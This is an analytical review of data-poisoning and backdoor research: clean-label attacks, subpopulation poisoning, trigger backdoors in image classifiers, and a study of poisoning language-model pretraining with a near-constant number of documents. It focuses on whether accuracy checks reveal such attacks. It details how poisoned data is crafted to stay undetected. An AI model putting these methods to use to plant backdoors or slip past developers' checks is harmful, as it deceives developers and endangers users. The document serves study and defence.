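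The boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average. Such a large rotation would put many points on the wrong side in two dimensions, but it need not in a space of 2,048 features, because ordinary photographs may hardly differ from one another in many of its directions. This fits Koh and Liang's explanation of their own attack, that the model overfits in a direction where the training data vary little.

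The perfect success rate depends on the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could always fit the poisoned image exactly. Shafahi and colleagues say that attackers shouldn't expect 100% success on such tasks in general.

### Training the whole network

If the developer retrains every layer, the features also change during training. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a small CIFAR-10 network, starting from weights already trained on clean data. A single poisoned image failed to change the prediction for the target airplane, because the early layers adjusted so that the poisoned frog again had the features of a frog, while the target kept the features of an airplane.

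The next attack used 50 poisoned images, each made from a different original with a faint copy of the target blended in. The network could no longer separate all of these images from the target, so training moved the target into the wrong class with them. The last layer's boundary hardly shifted. About 60% of these attacks made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog. For airplanes and frogs, the success rate was 53% with random targets and 70% with airplanes that the clean network was least sure about.

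Geiping and colleagues considered a harder case, in which the developer trains a new network from random starting weights that the attacker doesn't know. Ideally, the attacker would choose alterations that make the fully trained network give the target the wrong label. But testing each small adjustment this way would mean training another network, which is far too expensive. Gradient matching replaces this with a problem that the attacker can solve using one clean network. If learning the poisoned images moves the network's adjustable numbers in roughly the same direction as learning the mislabelled target would, normal training will teach the network the wrong answer without ever including the target. The attacker minimises

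B = 1 − (gₜ · gₚ)/(‖gₜ‖ ‖gₚ‖),

where gₜ is the gradient of the loss on the target with the attacker's label, and gₚ is the sum of the gradients of the loss on the poisoned images with their own, correct labels. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. B is 0 when they point in exactly the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. A limit on how far any pixel may change keeps the images looking natural.

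Geiping and colleagues altered 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 1% of the total, and trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network. Across ten targets, with eight newly trained networks for each, the networks gave the target the attacker's label 90% of the time. With the feature-collision objective in the same setting, the rate was 1.25%. On ImageNet, they altered 0.05% of more than a million images and succeeded on eight of ten targets, training only one network for each. They also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing how. The resulting model ranked the attacker's label first for the target in one of five runs, and among the top five labels in all five.

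| Attack | Model and data | Poisoned images | Success rate | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions (Koh and Liang) | Last layer of Inception v3, dogs and fish | 1, 2 or 10 | 57%, 77% or 99.8% | Not reported |
| Feature collision (Shafahi and colleagues) | Last layer of Inception v3, dogs and fish | 1 | 100% | Down 0.2 points on average |
| Feature collision with blended targets (Shafahi and colleagues) | All layers of a small network, CIFAR-10 | 50 | About 60% | Described as unnoticeable |
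| Gradient matching (Geiping and colleagues) | ResNet-18 from random weights, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 90% | Described as unaffected |
| Gradient matching (Geiping and colleagues) | ResNet-18 from random weights, ImageNet | Over 500 | 80% | Described as unaffected |

The measured change in the table comes from the easiest setting, where the developer retrains only one layer. Geiping and colleagues write that targeted poisoning doesn't noticeably degrade accuracy, citing Shafahi and colleagues among others. The claim is plausible for gradient matching, since the altered images still match their labels and make up at most 1% of the data. But a 0.2-point drop in accuracy when only the last layer is retrained is weak evidence about a network trained from scratch.

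### StingRay and its collateral damage

Suciu and colleagues designed StingRay to limit collateral damage, the wrong predictions that an attack causes on inputs other than its target. They were concerned that visible damage would make people trust the classifier less, which would reduce the value of fooling it.

The attacker starts from existing examples that resemble the target but already have the label the attacker wants. They make some features of these examples more like the target's, within limits meant to keep the label believable. They then use their own copy of the classifier to estimate how much harm each altered example does, and discard any that do too much. Before releasing the rest, they in effect run the developer's accuracy check themselves by estimating the performance drop ratio (PDR) for the whole set, and they call off the attack if it is too low. For the image classifier,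 the estimated PDR was within 0.03 of the true value even when the attacker knew only part of the model or data.

Suciu and colleagues tried StingRay on four applications. The table gives the results for white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model, its features and its training data. An attack succeeded if the target received the attacker's chosen label.

| Application | Type of model | Attacks | Average poisoned examples | Success rate | PDR |
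|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (CIFAR-10) | Neural network | 100 | 16 | 70% | 0.97 |
| Android malware detection | Linear classifier | 1,717 | 77 | 50% | 0.99 |
| Predicting which software flaws attackers will exploit | Linear classifier | 1,932 | 7 | 6% | 1.00 |
| Predicting data breaches at organisations | Random forest (many decision trees) | 2,002 | 18 | 34% | 0.98 |

The PDR compares accuracies for images. For the other datasets, it compares F1 scores because they contain far more harmless cases than harmful ones.

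The image classifier had the largest drop. The clean model was 78% accurate, so a PDR of 0.97 means a loss of about 2.3 percentage points. An attack aimed at a single image therefore caused about 230 more errors per 10,000 images. Suciu and colleagues traced the loss to test images similar to the target, because the poisoned model gave them the attacker's label too. They thought an attacker could reduce the loss by making the poisoned images more specific to the target, but would then need more of them.

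A developer who also had a clean model and scored it and the poisoned model on separate test sets of 10,000 images would see a drop of about four standard errors. That is large enough to detect if accuracy varied little between training runs. StingRay is therefore an exception to the claim that targeted attacks leave no trace in overall accuracy, even though it was designed to leave none.

The damage to the malware detector was much smaller. Its F1 score was 94%, so a PDR of 0.99 is a loss of about 0.9 points of F1. The loss in overall accuracy would be even smaller, because only 4.5% of the apps in the dataset are malicious. If precision and recall were equal, the detector would make about 54 errors per 10,000 apps before the attack and 63 after it, so accuracy would fall by less than 0.1 points. The 77 poisoned apps were about 0.1% of the training data. To check whether such apps would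 keep their labels, Suciu and colleagues altered real apps that antivirus tools considered harmless and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many such tools, and 89% still passed.

The attack on exploit prediction hardly ever worked, so its PDR of 1.00 is less impressive than it looks. The attacker could post misleading tweets about software flaws but couldn't change the entries in public vulnerability databases, which the classifier also used. In breach prediction, the success rate was 63% in one scenario and 5% in another where the attacker could influence fewer features. The success rate against the malware detector also fell, from 50% to 12% when the attacker knew only 60% of its features and to 3% when the attacker knew only 20%.

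It is unclear how much StingRay's safeguards contributed. In their experiments on partial knowledge, Suciu and colleagues left out the step that discards harmful examples. The full-knowledge attacks in that series had the same success rates and PDRs on images and malware as the attacks in the table. Either the step made little difference, or the attacks in the table also ran without it.

The image attack also had advantages that a real attacker might lack. The attacker's label was always the one the classifier ranked second for the target, which should be the easiest to produce. Suciu and colleagues also updated an already trained network with small batches of 32 images, at least four of them poisoned. Shafahi and colleagues object that this may be unrealistic. Someone who leaves images on the web for a developer to collect can't control which batches they end up in.

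### How much success depends on the test conditions

By 2020, attacks had been tested on different networks, with different training methods and limits on visible changes, so their published success rates were hard to compare. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt several attacks in their original settings and then changed one condition at a time, averaging results over 100 trials with random targets. In their original settings, feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials and convex polytope, a related method that surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images, succeeded in 88%.

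The original experiments left out some ordinary training practices. Most developers of image classifiers use data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops the training images so that the network doesn't learn irrelevant details. Many also use a different optimisation method from the one in those experiments. With both changes, the success rate of feature collision fell to 51% and that of convex polytope to 19%. Every attack also became less effective when Schwarzschild and colleagues limited changes to each pixel to at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels. Without a strict limit, some of the supposedly clean-label images were visibly damaged, including one of a cat that had become unrecognisable. A human checker might well have rejected them.

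They also argue that the poisoned share of the training data, the usual measure of an attacker's effort, is a poor basis for comparing attacks. Altering 1% of a small dataset may have a very different success rate from altering 1% of a large one.

Geiping and colleagues ran gradient matching on this benchmark, training from scratch with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and the limit of 8 brightness levels. Feature collision succeeded in 0% to 3% of trials, depending on the network. Gradient matching succeeded in 45% of trials when the attacker designed the poisoned images on ResNet-18, the type of network that the developer used. The same images worked in 36% of trials on a similar network and 8% on a less similar one. When the attacker designed the images using all three types of network, the rates rose to 49%, 38% and 35%. All of these rates are well below the 90% that gradient matching reached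 in their own experiments, where the limit was 16 levels.

These results weaken the claim that targeted poisoning is reliable, but they don't make it easier to detect by accuracy. A failed attack may also leave accuracy unchanged, so a developer can't tell from steady accuracy whether an attack failed, succeeded or never took place.

### Why some targets are harder than others

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, revised in September 2026, measures how much success varies between targets, mainly with gradient matching on CIFAR-10. In one experiment, the attacker tried to make the model assign each of the nine wrong labels to each of 100 airplane pictures, with eight training runs for each of the 900 combinations of picture and label. The average success rate was 79%, but it varied widely. The attack worked in every run for 59% of the combinations, and in fewer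 than 40% of runs for 17% of them.

The paper proposes four ways to predict how hard a target will be without attacking it. Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) measures how consistently clean networks classify the target correctly during training:

EPA = (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ 1{fₘ,ₙ(x) = y}.

Here x is the target and y its correct label, M is the number of clean networks, N is the number of passes each makes through the training data, and fₘ,ₙ is network m after pass n. The term in braces is 1 when the network is right and 0 otherwise. With 100 networks and 40 passes, EPA is the share of 4,000 checks in which a network gave the target its correct label. The dominant prediction score replaces y with the label the networks chose most often, so a developer can use it when the correct label is unknown.

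The other two measures also take the attacker's chosen label into account. Poisoning distance is the smallest step that changes a clean network's prediction for the target to the chosen label, when the network's parameters are moved in the direction that makes that label more likely. The budget lower bound estimates the smallest share of poisoned data that could make training end at the changed network.

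EPA distinguished the hardest targets from the easiest well. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 airplanes with the highest EPA and 94% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. The gap between hard and easy targets was wider when the attacker poisoned fewer images. For pictures of dogs, poisoning 1% of the training images worked at least 96% of the time on both hard and easy targets, while poisoning 0.1% worked 26% of the time on hard targets and 66% on easy ones. The network's confidence at the end of training predicted vulnerability less well than EPA did. In one comparison, confidence was above 99.8% both for a group of airplanes on which attacks succeeded 47% of the time and for a group on which they succeeded 91% of the time.

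Some of the easiest targets are images that clean networks already get wrong. Clean networks classified one picture of a car correctly in under 3% of checks, and attacks on it succeeded 99% of the time. Changing one wrong answer to another doesn't lower accuracy, even if the target is in the test set. An attacker with many possible targets can pick images like this, but one who needs a particular invoice to get through a filter can't switch to an easier target.

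EPA predicts attack success less well for ordinary targets. In a random sample of 200 airplanes, its correlation with the success rate of gradient matching was only −0.14, though it was −0.51 for another attack, bullseye polytope. The measures that include the attacker's label also make mistakes. For each of the ten classes, the paper compares the hardest wrong label to produce with the easiest. Poisoning distance and the budget lower bound each ranked the two correctly in eight classes, and both failed for horses.

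On TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes and only 500 training images in each, EPA sometimes misjudged which targets were easy to attack. In one test, gradient matching succeeded on 66% of the targets that EPA rated hardest to attack and 25% of those it rated easiest. The paper attributes this to underfitting, saying that the networks had too few examples to learn each class well, so their predictions during training were too erratic to show which targets were vulnerable.

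## Experiments that break one class or group

Subpopulation poisoning has to change many predictions, so it should lower overall accuracy more than an attack on a single input. In the experiments that introduced it, the attacked groups made up roughly 1% of the data or less, and for some models most of the small loss in overall accuracy came from inputs outside the group. A later experiment with recordings of trucks seems to show a whole class failing without lowering overall accuracy, but its figures don't show whether a model trained on clean data could recognise trucks.

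### How an attacker picks a group and poisons it

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020), the attacker can't see the developer's training data or change existing examples. They can only add new ones, for instance by posting them where the developer will collect them. They also have similar data, and in most of the experiments they know what type of network the developer trains.

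Jagielski and colleagues choose groups in two ways. FeatureMatch selects all examples that share certain recorded attributes, such as a person's race and age bracket. ClusterMatch doesn't need such records. The attacker trains a network on their own data, then uses a standard clustering program to sort the examples into 100 clusters based on the features the network computes. The examples in a cluster may share a recognizable trait, such as showing small planes against a pale sky, or one that has no name.

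To poison the group, the attacker takes real examples of it from their own data, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training data. The poisoning rate α is the number of added examples divided by the size of the group, so α = 1 means one mislabeled example for each member. A person who checked the added examples would see that the labels were wrong, so this isn't clean-label poisoning.

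Jagielski and colleagues then compare the error rates of the clean and poisoned models. Target damage is the poisoned model's increase in error within the group, and collateral damage is its increase outside the group. Both use test examples the attacker has never seen, so the attack has to work on new members of the group.

Attackers concentrate false labels in one class or group to keep the damage local. When *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* instead spread false labels across all ten handwritten digits, the most sensitive model lost 7.05 percentage points of accuracy at a poisoning rate of 20%. Its macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, fell by almost the same amount. A random forest, however, lost at most 0.75 points.

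### Losses inside and outside the group

Jagielski and colleagues tested the attack on small photographs (CIFAR-10), faces classified by gender (UTKFace), film reviews (IMDB) and census records (UCI Adult). The table gives the averages for the five most damaged clusters in each dataset, at α = 1.

| Data | Model | Clean accuracy | Average group size | Target damage (points) | Collateral damage (points) |
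|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small network | 80.3% | 121 | 32.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Large network, all layers retrained | 86.3% | 181 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace | Large network, last layer retrained | 84.6% | 48 | 13.2 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace | Large network, all layers retrained | 96.3% | 38 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| IMDB | BERT, last layers retrained | 88.9% | 171 | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| IMDB | BERT, all layers retrained | 91.3% | 136 | 12.9 | 0.5 |
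| UCI Adult | Small network | 83.7% | 45 | 34.3 | 1.4 |

In the most damaging case, adding 126 images to 25,000 raised the error rate on one CIFAR-10 cluster by 74 percentage points. FeatureMatch did less damage but could target groups with an obvious meaning. In the census data, accuracy on Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% at α = 2.

The weighted sum from earlier gives the effect of these attacks on overall accuracy. With all layers retrained, the face clusters averaged 38 of the attacker's 7,000 images, or about 0.5%. If the attacked cluster has the same share of the test set, the target damage lowers overall accuracy by 0.2 points. The collateral damage adds 2.9 points, for a total of about 3.1. That is roughly 190 new errors on the 6,054 test images, about 13 of them in the attacked cluster. For the large CIFAR-10 network, the same calculation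 gives a total of about 1.7 points, with less than half a point from the attacked cluster.

Jagielski and colleagues call the attacks "extremely stealthy", which fits the results for film reviews and for the face model with only its last layer retrained, but fits the other face model poorly. The 3.1-point fall in that model's accuracy is more than seven standard errors on a test set that size, even if the developer scores the two models on separate sets. Sampling error therefore can't explain the fall, although variation between training runs might explain part of it. A developer who noticed it would still have trouble finding the cause, because most of the new errors are in faces the attacker wasn't targeting.

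An attacker probably couldn't count on as much target damage as these figures show. Most of them describe the five worst clusters out of 100, and picking the largest of many noisy measurements exaggerates the effect. A face cluster of average size would have about 33 test images, so each image moves its error rate by about three percentage points. For the most damaged face cluster, target damage was 50% at α = 1 and 45.5% at α = 2, though adding more false examples should have increased it. An attacker who doesn't know the developer's type of network also does less damage. When Jagielski and colleagues built the CIFAR-10 clusters with a different network, target damage fell to around 16%, with collateral damage of at most 2%.

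### Why some groups are easier to break

ClusterMatch usually did more damage than FeatureMatch, and it worked better with features from the network's last layer than with raw pixels. On CIFAR-10, average damage to the five worst-hit clusters was 32.7% with those features and 18.7% with pixels. The attack seems to work best on groups that are already distinct in the model's features. The gradient-matching attack described earlier also worked better on clusters. When Jagielski and colleagues gave it 30 targets at once, it changed 13.4% of the predictions if the targets came from one cluster and 7.2% if they were random images from one class.

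Jagielski and colleagues also prove a limit on defences. Suppose the training data consist of n examples in k separate groups, and the learner labels each group using only that group's examples. The smallest group has at most n/k examples. If an attacker adds the same number with the opposite label, the learner has equal evidence for both answers, so it has less than an even chance of producing the clean model. Real models don't fully fit this description, since no group in the experiments fell to 0% accuracy, even with two false examples for each member. The proof also covers only automatic defences, and they accept that a carefully labelled validation set might reveal an attack if the developer knew which groups to include.

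In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023), Rose, Suya and Evans of the University of Virginia studied how much the difficulty of an attack varies between groups. They used a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a straight boundary. Their attack starts with a target model that misclassifies the group, then adds poisoned examples that pull the trained model towards that target. They define difficulty as the number of poisoned examples needed to make the model misclassify half the group, divided by the size of the clean training set.

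One study attacked 12,317 groups in artificial two-dimensional datasets. Where the classes overlapped and the model trained on clean data was inaccurate, nearly every group was easy to break. In one such dataset, breaking the hardest group took poisoned examples equal to 3.5% of the training set. In a dataset with well-separated classes, breaking a group took from just over 5% to almost 36%, depending on the group.

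The difference came mainly from where a group lay. The boundary can swing across a group at the edge of its class without crossing much else, but it can't reach a group in the middle without misclassifying the examples around it. Rose and colleagues capture this with the loss difference,

L(target model) − L(clean model),

where both losses are on the clean training data. A small difference means that some model gets the group wrong while still fitting the rest of the data nearly as well as the clean model does. The loss difference correlated strongly with difficulty. The size of the group didn't, and neither did the clean model's accuracy on it.

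This is a problem for a developer who relies on accuracy to detect attacks, because an attacker looking for the easiest group to attack will tend to find one they can break with little harm to the others. The link is indirect, since loss and accuracy can change differently.

The census data showed the same pattern across 2,736 groups. In *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* (2022), an earlier interactive article by the same team, breaking the group of people who had never married took 1,490 poisoned examples, while breaking the group of divorced craft and repair workers took 281. The clean model had classified everyone in both groups correctly. A group's description did not reliably predict how hard it was to break. Difficulty was 0.02 for female clerical workers recorded as "unmarried" but 0.07 for those recorded as "not in family". Groups were often easier to break if many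 people with the same attributes belonged to the other income class, but even groups that matched on this differed widely in difficulty. A developer would therefore struggle to list in advance the groups that most need watching.

Rose and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to more complex models. A neural network's decision boundary can bend, so a group in the middle of a class may be less protected by its position. Jagielski and colleagues found that large networks were generally more vulnerable than small ones, and suggest that large networks may learn boundaries more specific to each group.

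### A vehicle classifier that calls trucks cars

*Poisoned Acoustics*, a single-author preprint by Harrison Dahme, makes a stronger claim about stealth. Dahme used about 9,600 clips from *MELAUDIS*, a collection of street recordings from Melbourne, each of one vehicle. Cars make up 84.4% of the clips and trucks 2.7% (about 260 clips), and the rest are trams, buses, motorcycles and bicycles. He converted each clip into a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each frequency is over time, and trained a small image network to identify the type of vehicle.

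The attack changes the label of some truck samples in the training set to "car" without altering the sound. Dahme defines the attack success rate as the share of correctly labelled truck samples in the test set that the model classifies as cars. He trained three networks with different seeds at each poisoning rate.

| Trucks relabelled as cars | Overall accuracy | Test trucks called cars |
|---|---|---|
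| 0 | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| 96 | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| 192 | 86.4% | 95.7% |

Dahme also tried a backdoor by adding a bright square to the corner of 48 relabelled spectrograms. The network classified 94.87% of test trucks as cars, with or without the square. He concludes that a trigger is redundant when the attacked class is rare, because the false labels alone are enough to cause the misclassification.

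If the clean network recognised all the trucks, failing to recognise 95.7% of them should lower overall accuracy by 2.7% × 95.7%, or 2.6 percentage points. The reported drop in overall accuracy with 48 relabelled trucks is zero.

The preprint doesn't give the number of test trucks, but the percentages suggest there were 39. A rate of 94.87% is 37 out of 39. The confidence intervals for all three poisoning rates also match what three runs on 39 trucks would give. For example, the interval for 48 relabelled trucks fits three runs in which the model classified 36, 38 and 38 trucks as cars. Dahme puts the number of training trucks at about 182, which is 70% of 260, and 39 is 15% of the same total. If this inference is right and the other classes were split the same way, the test set had about 1,440 clips, and the missing 2.6 points would be about 37 of them.

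### Three ways to explain the unchanged accuracy

The poisoned network may have gained about as many correct answers on other clips as it lost on trucks. Suppose the clean network mislabeled 37 of the roughly 1,215 test cars as trucks. A network that almost never answers "truck" would get those cars right. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in a classifier of network traffic. As more attacks in the training data were labeled "benign", the model raised fewer false alarms but missed more real attacks. If the same thing happened with the trucks, Dahme's attack did destroy the network's ability to recognize them, and overall accuracy did not reflect the loss at all.

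Another possibility is that the clean network already misclassified most trucks as buses or trams. The attack would then have replaced one wrong answer with another, leaving accuracy unchanged.

Alternatively, the clean network may already have classified most trucks as cars. This would contradict the figure of "about 0%", but that figure is the only success rate given without a decimal place or a confidence interval.

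A confusion matrix for the clean network, which counts how often it gives each label to each class, would show which explanation is right, but the preprint doesn't include one. Overall accuracy can't show this, because a program that always answers "car" would score about 84.4% and have a perfect attack success rate without any poisoning. The clean network scored only 3.2 points more. If it classified every car correctly, it was right about only a fifth of the other vehicles. To get all the other vehicles right, it would have had to misclassify about 15% of cars.

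Trucks can be hard to recognise by sound. In *Classification of Vehicles Based on Audio Signals using Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* (2018), an unpoisoned classifier identified 20 of 40 trucks correctly, and labelled 11 as cars and nine as buses. *Improved Vehicle Sub-type Classification for Acoustic Traffic Monitoring* (2023) reports that a neural network misclassified over 90% of the truck recordings that human listeners had misclassified. Dahme's classifier and recordings were different, so we can't use these results to work out how well his network performed. But we can't assume that it was good at recognising trucks.

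The success rates at different levels of poisoning raise another doubt. Relabelling 48 trucks changes about 26% of the truck labels and leaves about 134 correct. Dahme also reports relabelling 192 trucks, but he says the training set contained only 182 and doesn't explain the discrepancy. If he relabelled every training truck, the network had no correctly labelled trucks to learn from, yet it classified the same share of test trucks as cars as it did when most labels were correct. Perhaps 48 false labels were already enough to ruin the class, as he argues. But if the clean network already classified most trucks as cars, the success rate would also be about the same at every level of poisoning, with or without the bright square.

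The amount of poisoning mattered more in other experiments. In the network-traffic study, relabelling 5% or 10% of attacks as benign had no measurable effect on how the model classified attacks. At 15%, the model missed 38.7% of attacks. The models are too different for this to refute Dahme's result, but it makes a near-total failure at 26% seem less typical.

Dahme says that variation between training runs would hide a 2.9-point loss, but he didn't measure that variation. In the network-traffic study, five clean models with different starting values averaged 85.5% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 8 points, which would easily hide a loss that size.

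Dahme is still right that a rare class has little weight in overall accuracy, but the experiment doesn't establish that 48 false labels made a network stop recognising trucks it had previously recognised.

### Rare classes and small test samples

A class's rarity can help an attacker in two ways. The attacker needs fewer false labels, because there are fewer correct ones to outweigh. Changing 26% of the truck labels takes 48 changes, while changing the same share of car labels would take about 1,500. A rare class also counts for little in overall accuracy, so its failure is harder to see. The first advantage isn't guaranteed, since Rose and colleagues found that a group's size did not predict how many poisoned examples it took to break. But their attack added optimised examples to a linear model's training data, while Jagielski and colleagues set the number of false labels in proportion to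 the group's size.

A developer can respond by measuring accuracy on each class separately, which removes the problem of weight. But a rare class usually has few test examples, so its accuracy is imprecise. For a class with n test examples and measured accuracy p, the Wilson interval gives a range that should contain the true accuracy about 95% of the time:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

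For small samples, the 95% Wilson interval is more reliable than adding and subtracting two standard errors. Suppose a clean network recognises 30 of 39 test trucks, or 77%, with an interval from 62% to 87%. If the next version recognises 25, its accuracy on trucks is 64%, with an interval from 48% to 77%. It misclassifies five more trucks, but the developer can't confidently say that the network has become worse.

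A collapse is much easier to see. If the next version recognised only two of the 39, the interval would be 1% to 17%, far below the old one. A check on trucks would therefore have exposed Dahme's attack if the clean network had recognised most of them, but it would probably miss an attack that let through only one truck in eight.

With separate test sets of 39 trucks each, and the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power as before, the smallest fall the developer could reliably detect is about 26 points, from 77% to 51%. Detecting a fall from 77% to 64% would take about 150 trucks in each set. Trucks make up 2.7% of traffic, so the developer would have to record and label around 5,600 vehicles for each set, unless they sought out trucks.

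## Experiments with hidden triggers and planted falsehoods

A developer worried about how a model handles trucks can record more of them and test the model on those. Testing for a backdoor the same way would require inputs that contain the trigger, which only the attacker knows. An ordinary test set contains no triggers, so accuracy falls only if learning the backdoor also worsens the model's answers on ordinary inputs. In experiments on image classifiers, the drop ranged from too small to measure to several percentage points. Researchers have used benchmarks to look for a similar drop in language models. They have also studied false claims planted in training text, which need no trigger.

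### A buyer who checks accuracy

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays another company to train a neural network. The customer chooses the network's design and supplies the training data, and the company returns the trained network. Because the customer doesn't fully trust the company, they score the network on validation data that the company has never seen. They accept the network if

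A(F, D) ≥ a*,

where A(F, D) is the accuracy of network F on the validation data D, and a* is the lowest accuracy the customer will accept. They might take a* from a contract, from their knowledge of the task or from a simpler model they trained themselves. A dishonest company has to meet this condition, but it can make the network do anything at all with inputs unlike those in D.

Such a company has more power than someone who can only alter data, because it also runs the training. Gu and colleagues still created their backdoors mainly by poisoning the data. They added copies of training images, each with a small mark and a false label, and trained the network on the combined set. In some cases they had to adjust the training settings before the network would learn.

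A clean network was 99.5% accurate on handwritten digits. Gu and colleagues trained 90 backdoored networks, one for every way of mislabeling one digit as another. On unmarked digits, their error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the clean network's, and some were slightly lower, so a customer who required 99% accuracy would have accepted all 90. On marked digits, the backdoored networks gave the attacker's label at least 99.9% of the time.

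Gu and colleagues then attacked a network that finds and classifies American traffic signs in photographs taken from a car. They trained three networks, each with a different sticker as the trigger, to classify stop signs with that sticker as speed-limit signs. The table gives accuracy on ordinary signs, followed by the attack success rate, the share of stickered stop signs that the network classified as speed-limit signs.

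| Network | Stop signs | Speed-limit signs | Warning signs | Overall accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.7% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 90.0% | – |
| Sticker A | 87.8% | 82.9% | 93.3% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Sticker B | 88.4% | 76.3% | 91.4% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Sticker C | 89.9% | 84.7% | 93.1% | 90.2% | 93.7% |

When researchers put a sticky note on a real stop sign, a backdoored network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

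The paper's introduction gives the loss of accuracy on ordinary signs as less than 1%. That is true of the networks with stickers A and C, but the one with sticker B lost 2.9 points. Most of that loss came from ordinary speed-limit signs, on which accuracy fell by 12 points. If these signs make up about 22% of the test set, as the overall figures suggest, they account for about 2.7 of the 2.9 points. A customer who set a* at 88% would have rejected only the network with sticker B, while one who set it at 85% would have accepted all three. The experiment used only one network per sticker, so some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs.

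In another version of the attack, the attacker trained the network to give a random wrong label to any sign with a sticker. It classified only 1.3% of stickered signs correctly. Its accuracy on ordinary signs was 86.4%, which Gu and colleagues call only marginally lower than the clean network's 90.0%. The drop would still be large enough for a customer who required 88% accuracy to reject the network.

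A backdoor that has to survive further training can lower overall accuracy more. Gu and colleagues imagined a second customer who downloads the American sign network and retrains its last layers on clean data to recognise Swedish signs. The resulting network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for a network retrained from a clean original. But the backdoor had weakened, and the network still classified 61.6% of stickered signs correctly. When they amplified the original network's response to the trigger, accuracy fell to 45.1% on stickered signs and 68.3% on ordinary ones. At the strongest setting, accuracy was 30.8% on stickered signs and 59.4% on ordinary ones, and any customer who had the retrained clean network for comparison would notice the 13-point loss on ordinary signs.

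### Why ordinary predictions can stay the same

Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, analyse an idealised classifier that learns the exact proportions of its training data. Suppose that a share ρ of the training examples contain the trigger and have the attacker's label t. For any input x, the classifier then gives label t the probability

P(t | x) = [(1 − ρ) p(x) c(x) + ρ q(x)] / [(1 − ρ) p(x) + ρ q(x)].

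Here p(x) is how common x is among ordinary inputs, q(x) is how common it is among inputs with the trigger, and c(x) is the probability that a clean classifier would give x the label t.

If x never occurs with the trigger, q(x) is zero and the formula reduces to c(x), so the prediction matches the clean classifier's. If x occurs only with the trigger, p(x) is zero and the probability of the attacker's label is 1, however small ρ is. The digit experiment came close to separating triggered and ordinary inputs in this way. Gu and colleagues checked that one corner was dark in every ordinary image and put the mark there, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

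Where the two kinds of input overlap, ordinary predictions change. If x is equally common in both and ρ is 1%, the probability of the attacker's label becomes 0.99c(x) + 0.01, a rise of at most one percentage point. Real networks only approximate this ideal, and their ordinary predictions can change even without overlap, as may have happened with sticker B.

Wang and colleagues also tested their own attack, designed mainly to survive attempts to remove a backdoor after training. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, the network classified 90.6% of ordinary images correctly and gave the attacker's label to 100% of triggered images from the other classes. On three other image collections, with the same percentage of images poisoned, the attack succeeded at least 99.5% of the time.

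The paper states that accuracy stays within 1–2% of clean models' accuracy, but its main comparison doesn't include a clean model's score. A developer with a clean model and stable training could detect a loss of one or two points. On TinyImageNet, accuracy fell as the share of poisoned data rose, from 86.6% at 0.5% to 83.1% at 5%. That might be a side effect of the attack, but networks with the older BadNets backdoor scored about 83% at every poisoning rate, so it is hard to know what a clean network would have scored.

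The comparison is more informative about whether accuracy reveals anything about a backdoor. Wang and colleagues ran seven attacks on the same network and data. The table shows four of them, each with 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned.

| Attack | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | 91.0% | 5.1% |
| SSBA | 91.1% | 48.3% |
| DSA | 91.1% | 97.8% |
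| BadNets | 91.3% | 100% |

The four poisoned networks have accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but their backdoors' success rates range from nearly zero to 100%. Even a developer who knew that all four were poisoned couldn't tell from accuracy which backdoors worked.

### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when its developers train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. It writes text instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels, so one accuracy figure can't summarize its performance. Developers instead use several benchmarks, each a separately scored set of questions with known answers.

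In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much poisoned text is needed to plant a backdoor during pretraining. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, but for a large model that would be an unrealistic amount to write.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard estimate of the best amount of text for a model's size. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. In each of these eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

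Each poisoned document paired a trigger phrase with random gibberish. A model with the backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. This behavior does little harm, but researchers can measure it before the later training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot.

Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by its perplexity,

exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ)),

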